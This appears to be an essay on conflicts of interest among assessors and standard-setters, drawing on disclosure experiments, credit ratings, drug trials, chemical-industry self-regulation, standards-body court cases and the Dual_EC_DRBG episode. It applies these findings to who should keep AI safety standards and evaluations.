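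Their experiment used jars of coins and 147 students. Some students, the estimators, guessed how much money was in each of six jars after seeing it for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others, the advisers, could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses, up to $5.

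In one group the advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Estimators in one of these two groups were not told about the conflict. In the other, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion explained how the adviser was paid. The jars held $18.16 on average, according to Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

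| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers exaggerated. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice, by about $2.50 on average, but advisers had raised their advice by $4.

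Cain suggests two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers who expect a warning to make people discount their advice may inflate it further to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

Estimators, like people in general, find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

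A flaw in the coin experiment is that students tended to underestimate the value of the coins in the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought estimators closer to the truth. That may be why a hidden conflict did not make their estimates less accurate. The difference in estimators' earnings between hidden and disclosed conflicts also fell just short of statistical significance.

A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four local houses, which participants could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed one $255,000. Even here, most of the increase over unconflicted advice came from the conflict itself, and disclosure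 added the rest.

### Later experiments on disclosure

At least one direct replication has reproduced the effect on advisers. FORRT's replication database lists a 2019 study by Sunita Sah as a successful replication of *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Sah also found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure, but found little or no support for effects on the people they advised, such as less accurate estimates, so the harm to recipients is less certain than the change in the advice.

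Other designs have not produced the effect. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found deceptive advice equally common with and without disclosure. Advisers did not expect disclosure to change the other person's behaviour drastically, and did not consider deception more acceptable after it, so there was little sign of either of Cain's mechanisms.

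In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They report that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews why experiments on disclosure disagree. Some found that feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm from disclosure. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. This is a fair point, since real advice is seldom so plainly dishonest, but Cain is defending his own finding.

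Disclosure looks more useful when it gives people a reason to avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money in which disclosure could help if advisers were able to avoid the conflict. An AI evaluator that has to publish its funders may turn down a developer's money. A developer that maintains the standard for its own models can avoid the conflict only by giving up the standard.

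Stewards also differ from these advisers in who reads their work. An estimator saw only one adviser's suggestion for each jar or house, whereas experts can study the text of a safety standard for months and use a disclosed stake to decide which clauses to examine. The laboratory results apply better to a customer who sees only a headline safety score and a note that the developer paid for the test, and who has little idea how much to discount the score. Moral licensing could also affect a steward, since a company that has disclosed its conflict may feel freer to interpret a threshold in its own favour, but the evidence for this comes from experiments in which students estimated the value of houses and jars of coins.

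### People who believe their own biased judgments

A steward who tries to be fair and fails is a harder problem than an adviser who exaggerates on purpose. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this unintentional failure "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

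Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first tested 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company under review had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

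The gap is modest, but the auditors had no real client to please and good reason to guard against bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The second experiment tested whether people believed their own slanted judgments. Its 112 participants worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their own side in public. They then gave the experimenter a private valuation and earned $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

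An agent who had slanted a valuation only for the client's benefit could now stop and try to collect the reward. But sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but they were $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

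The reward was only three dollars, so some agents may not have tried very hard, but their bets suggest that many believed their valuations. In a third experiment of the same kind, agents could stake their reward on their valuation being within $1.5 million of the experts' valuation. More than half took the bet, but only a quarter of the valuations were that close.

How the agents were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the chance of future business from the client. Those on a fixed fee still favoured their client's side, although they gained nothing from doing so. Paying a steward a flat fee may therefore not be enough to prevent bias if the steward still thinks of itself as working for the developer.

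This is compatible with the result from Gujarat, where new incentives made auditors much more truthful, though the two seem to conflict. Duflo and colleagues presented their experiment partly as a test of the claim that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial. But the new rules in Gujarat changed whom the auditors worked for as well as how they were paid. It is also harder for auditors to deceive themselves about a pollution reading than about a company's value, because an auditor who never took a sample knows that the reading is false.

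Much of a steward's work resembles valuing a company. Deciding whether AI has doubled the pace of progress means weighing incomplete evidence, and a bonus for accuracy is hard to design when nobody can establish the right answer. Moore and colleagues doubt that legal penalties would remove this kind of bias, because people cannot correct for an influence they underestimate. Their results are a reason to have different people defend a release and interpret the threshold, two jobs that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer currently combines.

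The experiments also show why the sincerity of a company's staff is poor evidence of sound judgment. Anthropic's researchers may well have believed that their models had not crossed the threshold in July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR leaned the same way, which is stronger evidence because they did not work for the company that wanted to release the models.

That difference may become harder to preserve. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in their companies with privileges like those of employees. The third experiment by Moore and colleagues provides limited evidence on whether such closeness matters. Some agents never met their clients, while others first spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns and hobbies. Agents who never met their clients were biased by $1.4 million on average,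 compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. A short chat is also a weak substitute for months in a company's offices.

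## Statistical studies of funding, job moves and control

Unlike laboratory experiments, statistical studies can follow professionals for years, using records of their judgments and later employers. But nobody assigned the conflicts of interest at random, so each study has to estimate what the judgments would have been without the conflict, and there is usually another possible explanation for the difference it finds.

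### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, while both agencies rated many of the same bonds.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings as the benchmark for S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, the gap disappeared.

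Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. That cut the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. A healthier economy cannot explain the change, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring higher fees and for bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The ratings model by Bolton and colleagues predicts part of this pattern, because agencies in the model are more tempted to inflate ratings for issuers who bring them a lot of business.

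The rival explanation is that issuers told S&P more once they were its customers, and that S&P might have been too harsh before 1974 because it knew too little. Some evidence supports this. After the change in payment, agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that charged investors, and their more optimistic ratings tended to go to companies that later earned higher profits. The concentration among weaker bonds fits both explanations, because a company that looks weak from outside has the most to gain from showing an agency good news in private. The role of fee size is harder to explain by information alone, although a larger fee may also buy more of an analyst's time.

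AI evaluation has the same ambiguity. A developer that pays an evaluator may also give it better access to the model, so a more favorable report could be better informed, biased or both. Researchers could check bond ratings against later defaults, but serious AI accidents are far rarer than defaults, so AI evaluations are harder to check this way.

### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Medicine has far more studies of this kind. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers papers that compared trials sponsored by drug and device makers with trials funded by others. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

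Much of that gap could arise without anyone distorting results. A company has good reason to pay for large trials only when earlier work suggests that a drug will succeed, while a public funder may test treatments with less certain prospects. Company trials would then get better results because they tested better drugs.

One of the review's smaller findings is harder to explain this way. In six papers that checked whether each study's conclusions matched its results, the two were 17% less likely to agree when industry had paid for the study. A good drug should improve the results and the conclusions together. The estimate is imprecise, with plausible values from 2% to 30%.

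Lundh and colleagues also found that the usual checks for bias, such as whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, could not account for the difference between sponsored and other studies. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the framing of the question, the choice of design, selective reporting and spin. For example, a company could test its drug against too low a dose of a competitor's, and a reviewer who checked only the randomisation would not detect the problem.

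The steward of a safety standard has the same kind of influence when it chooses which hazards to test for and what counts as passing. Checking the assessor's work would not reveal this influence.

### Analysts who leave for firms they have rated

The hope of a future job is harder to study than a fee, because people seldom write it down. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) looks for effects of this hope in the ratings that analysts gave to companies they later worked for. It compares these ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies and measures how the gap changed before the analyst moved.

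Before they left, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers. They showed no sign of doing this for the other companies they rated, so general generosity does not explain the inflation. An analyst who sincerely admired a company might have rated it highly and applied for a job there for the same reason. But market measures of credit quality indicated that the ratings of future employers had become less informative, which counts against the idea that the analysts simply knew those companies better.

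Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, reached a seemingly opposite result. She studied ratings of securitised products, which are bonds backed by pools of loans such as mortgages. Investment banks create and sell these products, and often hire analysts from the agencies that rate them.

Kempf linked the careers of 245 analysts at Moody's to 24,406 ratings of securities issued between 2000 and 2009. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated. She measured an analyst's accuracy by how far Moody's later corrected the original rating. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts could not protect their own records. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products at the same time were 78% (5.5 percentage points) more likely to be hired by one of these banks.

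Talented analysts may both rate accurately and get good jobs, so Kempf followed the same analysts as their chances of a banking job changed. She used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff, and departures by colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of security. A one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%, apparently because the prospect of a job made analysts work harder.

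Both results can be true because future employers' deals made up less than 10% of the securities that leaving analysts rated, according to Kempf's 2016 draft. On those deals, the analysts did worse than their colleagues during their last year at Moody's. An invented example, with errors measured in steps on the rating scale, shows how the average can hide this difference.

| Securities rated | Number | Average error of an analyst who later leaves | Average error of a colleague who stays |
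|---|---|---|---|
| Future employer's | 8 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Everyone else's | 92 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| All | 100 | 1.04 | 1.20 |

Analysts who leave are more accurate overall but still favour their future employers. Kempf also found signs of such favours in hiring. A bank was more likely to hire an analyst who had been optimistic about that bank's deals, whereas general optimism did not help analysts get jobs at banks.

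All the analysts in her comparison worked for Moody's, so it cannot reveal leniency that they all shared, and the period includes the years of inflated mortgage ratings before the financial crisis. An analyst's accuracy at the agency also doesn't cover what happens after the move. *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities* (2017) used LinkedIn profiles to find former rating analysts working for issuers. The more of them an issuer employed, the more likely its new securities were to get inflated ratings. These analysts may have shown their new employers how to exploit the agencies' methods, but issuers that already meant to do so may also have been more eager to hire them.

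Kempf argues that a broad ban on such moves would remove an incentive to do good work, and that a ban on joining firms the analyst has recently rated would weaken that incentive less. The narrower ban depends on there being many possible employers. If an AI evaluator assesses five frontier developers equally often and an employee later joins one of them, about a fifth of that employee's work will have concerned the new employer. A ban on joining any recently assessed developer could rule out nearly every frontier developer, making it almost as restrictive as the broad ban.

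### A safety programme run by the chemical industry

Chemical companies in the United States wrote their own standards, unlike bond analysts and drug researchers, who mostly apply standards that someone else wrote. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt.

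King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes how loosely the programme bound its members. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association, whose board consisted of chemical executives, could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

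King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical released by its toxicity. Firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members of the programme. From 1990, its first full year, non-members sped up their annual emissions cuts by about 11 percentage points, while members sped up theirs by less than 2.

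That gap held when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. A second measure, which tracked each firm's improvement relative to similar plants, also showed members improving more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment. Few firms joined or left during the period, so the adjusted test had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than other firms and left them less room for easy improvements.

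King and Lenox suggest that membership helped poor performers avoid scrutiny. Because every member had signed the same codes, outsiders could no longer easily tell which ones took them seriously. Campaigners may then have shifted their pressure to companies outside the programme.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this comparison cannot separate the effect of the programme from the effect of which firms choose to join. Companies struggling to cut pollution might join to get help, making the programme look worse than it is, while companies that were going to cut pollution anyway might also join and make it look better.

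Their solution relies on companies joining as a whole, while pollution comes from individual plants. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That might make the company more likely to join Responsible Care, but it should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. Comparing plants whose parent companies were more or less likely to join because of pressure like this at other plants gives a better estimate of the effect of membership. The method fails if companies pass cleaner techniques from one plant to another, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for this statistically and found no sign of it.

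Their first estimate, covering 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, put the effect of membership on air pollution per employee between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase, so a large benefit was very unlikely. They later estimated from 3,278 plants that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. The size of the increase evidently depends on the sample and method, and the earlier estimate is also consistent with membership having no effect.

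Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. A comparison of 2,963 plants over the same years found that members became less likely to have them. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If so, the programme worked where the companies' interests were already close to the public's.

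### What outside certification changed

The association later tried to make the programme more credible. From 2005 it required every member to be certified by independent auditors, with the first audits completed by the end of 2007. Researchers could therefore compare members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic used data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on how likely or severe accidents were. Since accidents are rare, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

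In an early draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that the auditors certified that a company had a management system for setting goals and tracking progress towards them. The auditors did not check emissions against a limit, so a plant with high emissions could pass if it had the right procedures. By 2002, government rules also covered about three-quarters of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so certification may have had little left to add.

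Certification of this type can be useful. ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, also certifies procedures, and Responsible Care modelled its own audits on it. According to Vidovic and colleagues, the two most systematic comparisons found that plants certified under ISO 14001 cut their pollution more than other plants. But companies generally choose whether to seek that certificate, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways the comparisons missed. Responsible Care, by contrast, made certification compulsory for all members, including reluctant ones.

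King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. This is a single comparison between two very different industries, but it suggests that an industry body has more influence when someone outside the industry can act on its findings.

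### Commercial stakes in a standards committee

A committee spreads control among several parties, so no single company can rewrite a standard when it becomes inconvenient, but it may also slow the work. Timothy Simcoe studied delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards and adopts them by rough consensus. Its work slowed markedly between 1993 and 2003, while the internet was changing from a research network into a commercial one.

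In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Simcoe used participants' email addresses to estimate how many worked for companies rather than universities or other non-commercial organisations. He then compared proposed standards, which firms might have to follow in their products, with documents that gave information or described experiments. These other documents did not have the force of a standard, so companies had less reason to fight over them. Commercial participation went with longer delays mainly for proposed standards. If harder technology or overworked volunteers had caused the slowdown, both kinds of document should have been delayed in much the same way.

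Companies may send more people to committees whose subjects are already contentious. The comparison between documents reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because a subject might be contentious only when a standard is at stake. Time to agreement also does not measure quality, since a standard that takes longer to agree on can be better.

Delay in revising a safety standard can help or harm a company, depending on the proposed change. A slow committee will frustrate a company that wants to loosen a limit before its next release. But if the committee is trying to close a loophole, the same company may benefit from prolonging the argument, even if it eventually loses, because it can keep selling under the old text in the meantime.

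### PyTorch after Meta gave up control

Few companies hand over a valuable technical asset, so there is little statistical evidence on what happens when they do. The best-studied case is PyTorch, software for building and training AI models. Meta released it in 2016 and transferred it in September 2022 to a new PyTorch Foundation within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. According to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), the first governing board would have representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. BigDATAwire's *Meta Transitions PyTorch to the Linux Foundation* (2022) reported that more than 2,400 people had contributed to the software by then.

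*Igniting Innovation* (Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle, 2024) compares contributions to PyTorch before and after the transfer. Meta contributed less afterwards and outside companies contributed more. The increase came mainly from chip makers, while contributions from companies that simply use PyTorch in their own products changed little.

This fits Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership. A chip maker wants PyTorch to run well on its hardware, but the work is a risky investment while another company can change the software's direction at will. Once Meta gave up that power, the investment became safer, but Meta had less reason to pay for software it no longer controlled. Wider participation after a transfer therefore increases the total amount of work only if outsiders add more than the former owner withdraws.

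Two other events within three months of the transfer could together have produced much the same pattern of fewer contributions from Meta and more from chip makers. In November 2022 Meta announced that it would cut more than 11,000 jobs, and at the end of that month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment in AI chips. Comparing PyTorch with similar software can control for a general boom in AI, but not for a shock that hit Meta alone.

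Contributions also measure effort rather than impartiality. Every company on the first board had a commercial interest in the software, so Meta had shared control with other interested parties. That may be enough for software, because a rival can object if a change favours one company's chips. But if such a board ran a safety standard, all its members might prefer a weaker limit. The PyTorch case does suggest that a custodian should plan for the former owner to send fewer engineers, and find other people or money to maintain the tests.

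### How far the results agree with the experiments

Field evidence and historical records both suggest that assessors favor the companies that pay them. Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when the plants stopped choosing and paying them, and S&P rated issuers more generously when they started paying. The Gujarat result is stronger because the colleges repeated the auditors' readings and found that the earlier reports were false. A bond rating can't be checked this way on the day an agency issues it.

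The inflated ratings that analysts gave to future employers also fit the experiments by Moore and colleagues, in which people's judgments leaned towards the side they worked for. However, the chance of future business made no significant difference to private valuations in the laboratory, while a likely job seems to have influenced analysts' ratings. Two differences could help explain this, since a well-paid banking career is a much larger prize than anything the experimenters offered, and analysts may publish ratings that they do not privately believe.

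Kempf's main result has no counterpart in the experiments. Participants could not build a reputation that would attract other employers, so the experiments were unlikely to show that ambition can make an assessor more careful. Her findings are a reason to be wary of applying the laboratory results to every kind of career conflict.

The findings differ most on outside checks. More honest auditing in Gujarat led plants to pollute less, whereas certification under Responsible Care made no detectable difference. The most likely explanation is that the Gujarat auditors measured pollution against a limit that the regulator enforced, while the Responsible Care auditors checked procedures under the chemical industry's own codes. Outside assessment of an AI developer would probably have as little effect as Responsible Care certification if the developer's standard required only a process for managing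 risk.

None of the experiments tested a change in who controls the rules, because their participants could not rewrite them. The evidence on such changes comes mainly from Responsible Care, one internet standards body and one piece of software, and only Responsible Care concerned safety.

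## Case histories from standards bodies

Engineers, banks and government agencies have kept standards for far longer than anyone has tested AI models. Some of their disputes ended in court or in a public inquiry, and these show in unusual detail how a conflict of interest works. But a case reaches court only when somebody complains and has evidence, so these histories are much more useful for learning how a steward can go wrong than for estimating how often it happens.

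### A boiler code used against a competitor

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit that publishes engineering codes and does not sell boilers. Its boiler code was advisory, but 46 U.S. states had adopted it, so a device that failed the code was very hard to sell. Volunteers did much of the work, and many of them worked in the industries the codes covered. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes how two of these volunteers used one paragraph of the code against a competitor.

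A heating boiler can explode if its water runs low, so the code required a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a company called Hydrolevel began selling one with a time delay, which kept it from shutting off the fuel every time surging and bubbling made the water level dip briefly. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from McDonnell & Miller for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

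John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. James and Hardin then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code, and worded it so that the answer would be no. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin, as they did all such letters, and the rules let him answer alone if he treated the answer as unofficial.

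Hardin therefore replied to a question he had helped to write. He warned that a device with a time delay could not ensure that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was bad engineering, since a device with a delay could still stop the fuel in time if it was mounted slightly higher. ASME's secretary signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

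Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and complained. By then James had become chairman of the subcommittee, and he presented its recommendation to the main committee and suggested a warning paragraph for the reply. In the reply, ASME conceded that the code did not forbid time delays but also confirmed the intent of the first letter, and customers stayed wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated, did not discover that James had helped write the original question, and praised him for being forthright. His part became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

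### Why the Court held ASME liable

ASME argued that it should not have to pay for what volunteers had done without its approval and for somebody else's benefit. Six of the nine justices ruled against it, and five of them relied on apparent authority, the legal principle that an organisation is liable for the acts of people who appear to speak on its behalf. Whatever Hardin's motives were, his letter did harm because it had ASME's reputation behind it.

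The Court also considered what each possible rule would encourage. If ASME were liable only for misconduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its volunteers did. If it were liable only when volunteers meant to help ASME, the rule would not cover volunteers who were helping their employers, which is the main danger. Only ASME could supervise all of its volunteers, so the Court wanted to give it a reason to do so.

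Justice Powell objected in dissent that ASME had gained nothing from the fraud and that it answered between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. The trial court had ordered ASME to pay more than $7 million, but an appeal court found the award excessive and sent it back for recalculation. McDonnell & Miller had settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. Powell's objection was reasonable, because a nonprofit may stop answering questions if one dishonest volunteer can bankrupt it.

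As a remedy, ASME began publishing all written inquiries about its codes with its answers, and correcting the answers that turned out to be wrong. If it had done so in 1971, Hydrolevel could have challenged the letter as soon as it appeared. An AI developer could do the same with its rulings on what its safety thresholds mean.

One proven fraud among tens of thousands of answers a year is weak evidence of how common such frauds were. The small number of known cases is not very reassuring either, because ASME's own investigation missed this one. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because of his skill at influencing the bodies that wrote codes, and called this a "planned strategy" behind the company's market share of more than 70%.

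*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2011) still argues that members with a stake in the outcome make a valuable contribution when a committee balances the interests, everyone discloses their own, and all act in good faith. The Hydrolevel case does not refute this, because a balanced committee never saw the letter before it went out. But disclosure alone would have done little, and ASME needed a rule barring anyone with a stake in the answer from handling the question.

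### Winning a vote without breaking a rule

A vote by a large membership does not remove the problem. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association revises every three years. The association had more than 31,500 members, including firefighters, insurers, trade unionists and manufacturers. In 1980 a company that made plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls, asked the association to approve it alongside steel conduit. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

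Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied's 155 recruits included sales agents, their employees and the wife of a sales director. The group spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses, and its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against plastic conduit at the meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because, it held, the steel companies had got round its rules but not violated them.

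A jury found that Allied had broken no rule and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, because the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the process, and it awarded the plastic company $3.8 million, to be tripled under antitrust law.

Allied replied that because so many governments adopt the code as law, it had only been lobbying, which American antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a private association is not a legislature when some of the people deciding have money at stake. It also held that Allied could not use the association's rules as an excuse if those rules failed to stop commercial interests from biasing the outcome.

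The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in its 1987 code, so the steel companies may have gained only a few years from the vote. The Court was deciding a question of antitrust law, and its ruling does not establish whether approval in 1980 would have been safe. The danger for a body that keeps AI safety standards is that the company with the most employees can bring the most voters. Making new members wait a year before voting would have defeated this plan, but a company could get around that rule by enrolling people a year earlier.

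### A random-number generator from a spy agency

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, writes encryption standards that companies use worldwide. It has no products to protect, but the law requires it to consult the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA protects the government's communications and also intercepts other people's, and its interception work benefits from encryption flaws that nobody else knows about.

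Encryption depends on secret keys, and software makes keys with a generator that turns a secret starting number into a stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four of these generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA.

Dual_EC uses two fixed, public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a whole number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is impractical. At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*. It calculates *sQ* and releases most of the result as output, then calculates *sP* to get its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

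*sP* = *s*(*dQ*) = *d*(*sQ*).

Someone who knows *d* can multiply the point behind the output by *d*, get the next secret number, and predict all the generator's later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, which leaves about 65,000 possibilities that a computer can easily try. Nobody else can tell from *P* and *Q* whether such a trapdoor exists.

*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. In it, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten identifies two warnings that should each have led NIST to drop Dual_EC. NIST learned in 2005 that a trapdoor was possible, and in 2006 researchers showed that the output was slightly biased, a basic failing in a random-number generator.

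NIST deferred to the NSA both times. The NSA insisted that the bias needed no fix. Holding back more of each output, the obvious fix, would also have closed the trapdoor. To address the trapdoor, NIST gave users a method for generating their own points, but it recommended the NSA's points and required any product seeking its validation to include them.

NIST's staff had reasons for this. The Defense Department was already using Dual_EC, and the staff thought a trapdoor was unlikely. They were also short of time and had no expert on elliptic curves among them. Much of the text came from an industry committee that included both NIST and the NSA, and Felten thought NIST took too much of that committee's work for granted. NIST's staff later told the reviewers that they should have asked whether to standardise anything that could have a trapdoor, rather than whether they believed there was one.

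Approval by a second standards body gave buyers less independent assurance than it seemed to, because the NSA had shaped both versions of the standard. Techdirt's *Details Reveal Crypto Standard Controlled By NSA; And How Canada Helped* quotes a New York Times report on leaked NSA memos about the international version. According to one memo, the agency submitted a rewrite of the draft and eventually became the sole editor.

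### Withdrawal and repair

In September 2013 the press published documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden about an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST (2013) advised people to stop using Dual_EC and reopened the standard for comment. By then more than 50 validated products included the generator, and some versions of a popular encryption library used it by default. NIST removed Dual_EC from the draft in 2014 and kept the other three generators. *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker and Kelsey, 2015) set out the final revised standard, and NIST (2015) attributed the removal to public concern about Dual_EC's security.

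Felten judged it highly likely that the NSA had built a trapdoor, but nobody has published the number *d* that would prove it. He argued that NIST would have been wrong to accept the NSA's points even if the agency was innocent, because the suspicion alone made people less willing to use the standard.

A second set of NSA numbers shows that suspicion is not reliable evidence of wrongdoing. NIST's 2000 digital signature standard included elliptic curves that the NSA had generated from unexplained starting values, called seeds. Felten pointed out that if the NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds to find a weak one. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* traced the seeds to timestamps, which makes a deliberate search much less plausible.

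The NSA had the same conflict of interest in both cases. It probably abused its position with Dual_EC but probably not with the curves. Outsiders needed 26 years to learn that the curves' seeds were ordinary. NIST could have prevented the controversy by choosing the seeds itself in a public draw. An AI safety benchmark could also choose its hidden questions by a public draw from a larger pool, so nobody would have to trust a person to pick them.

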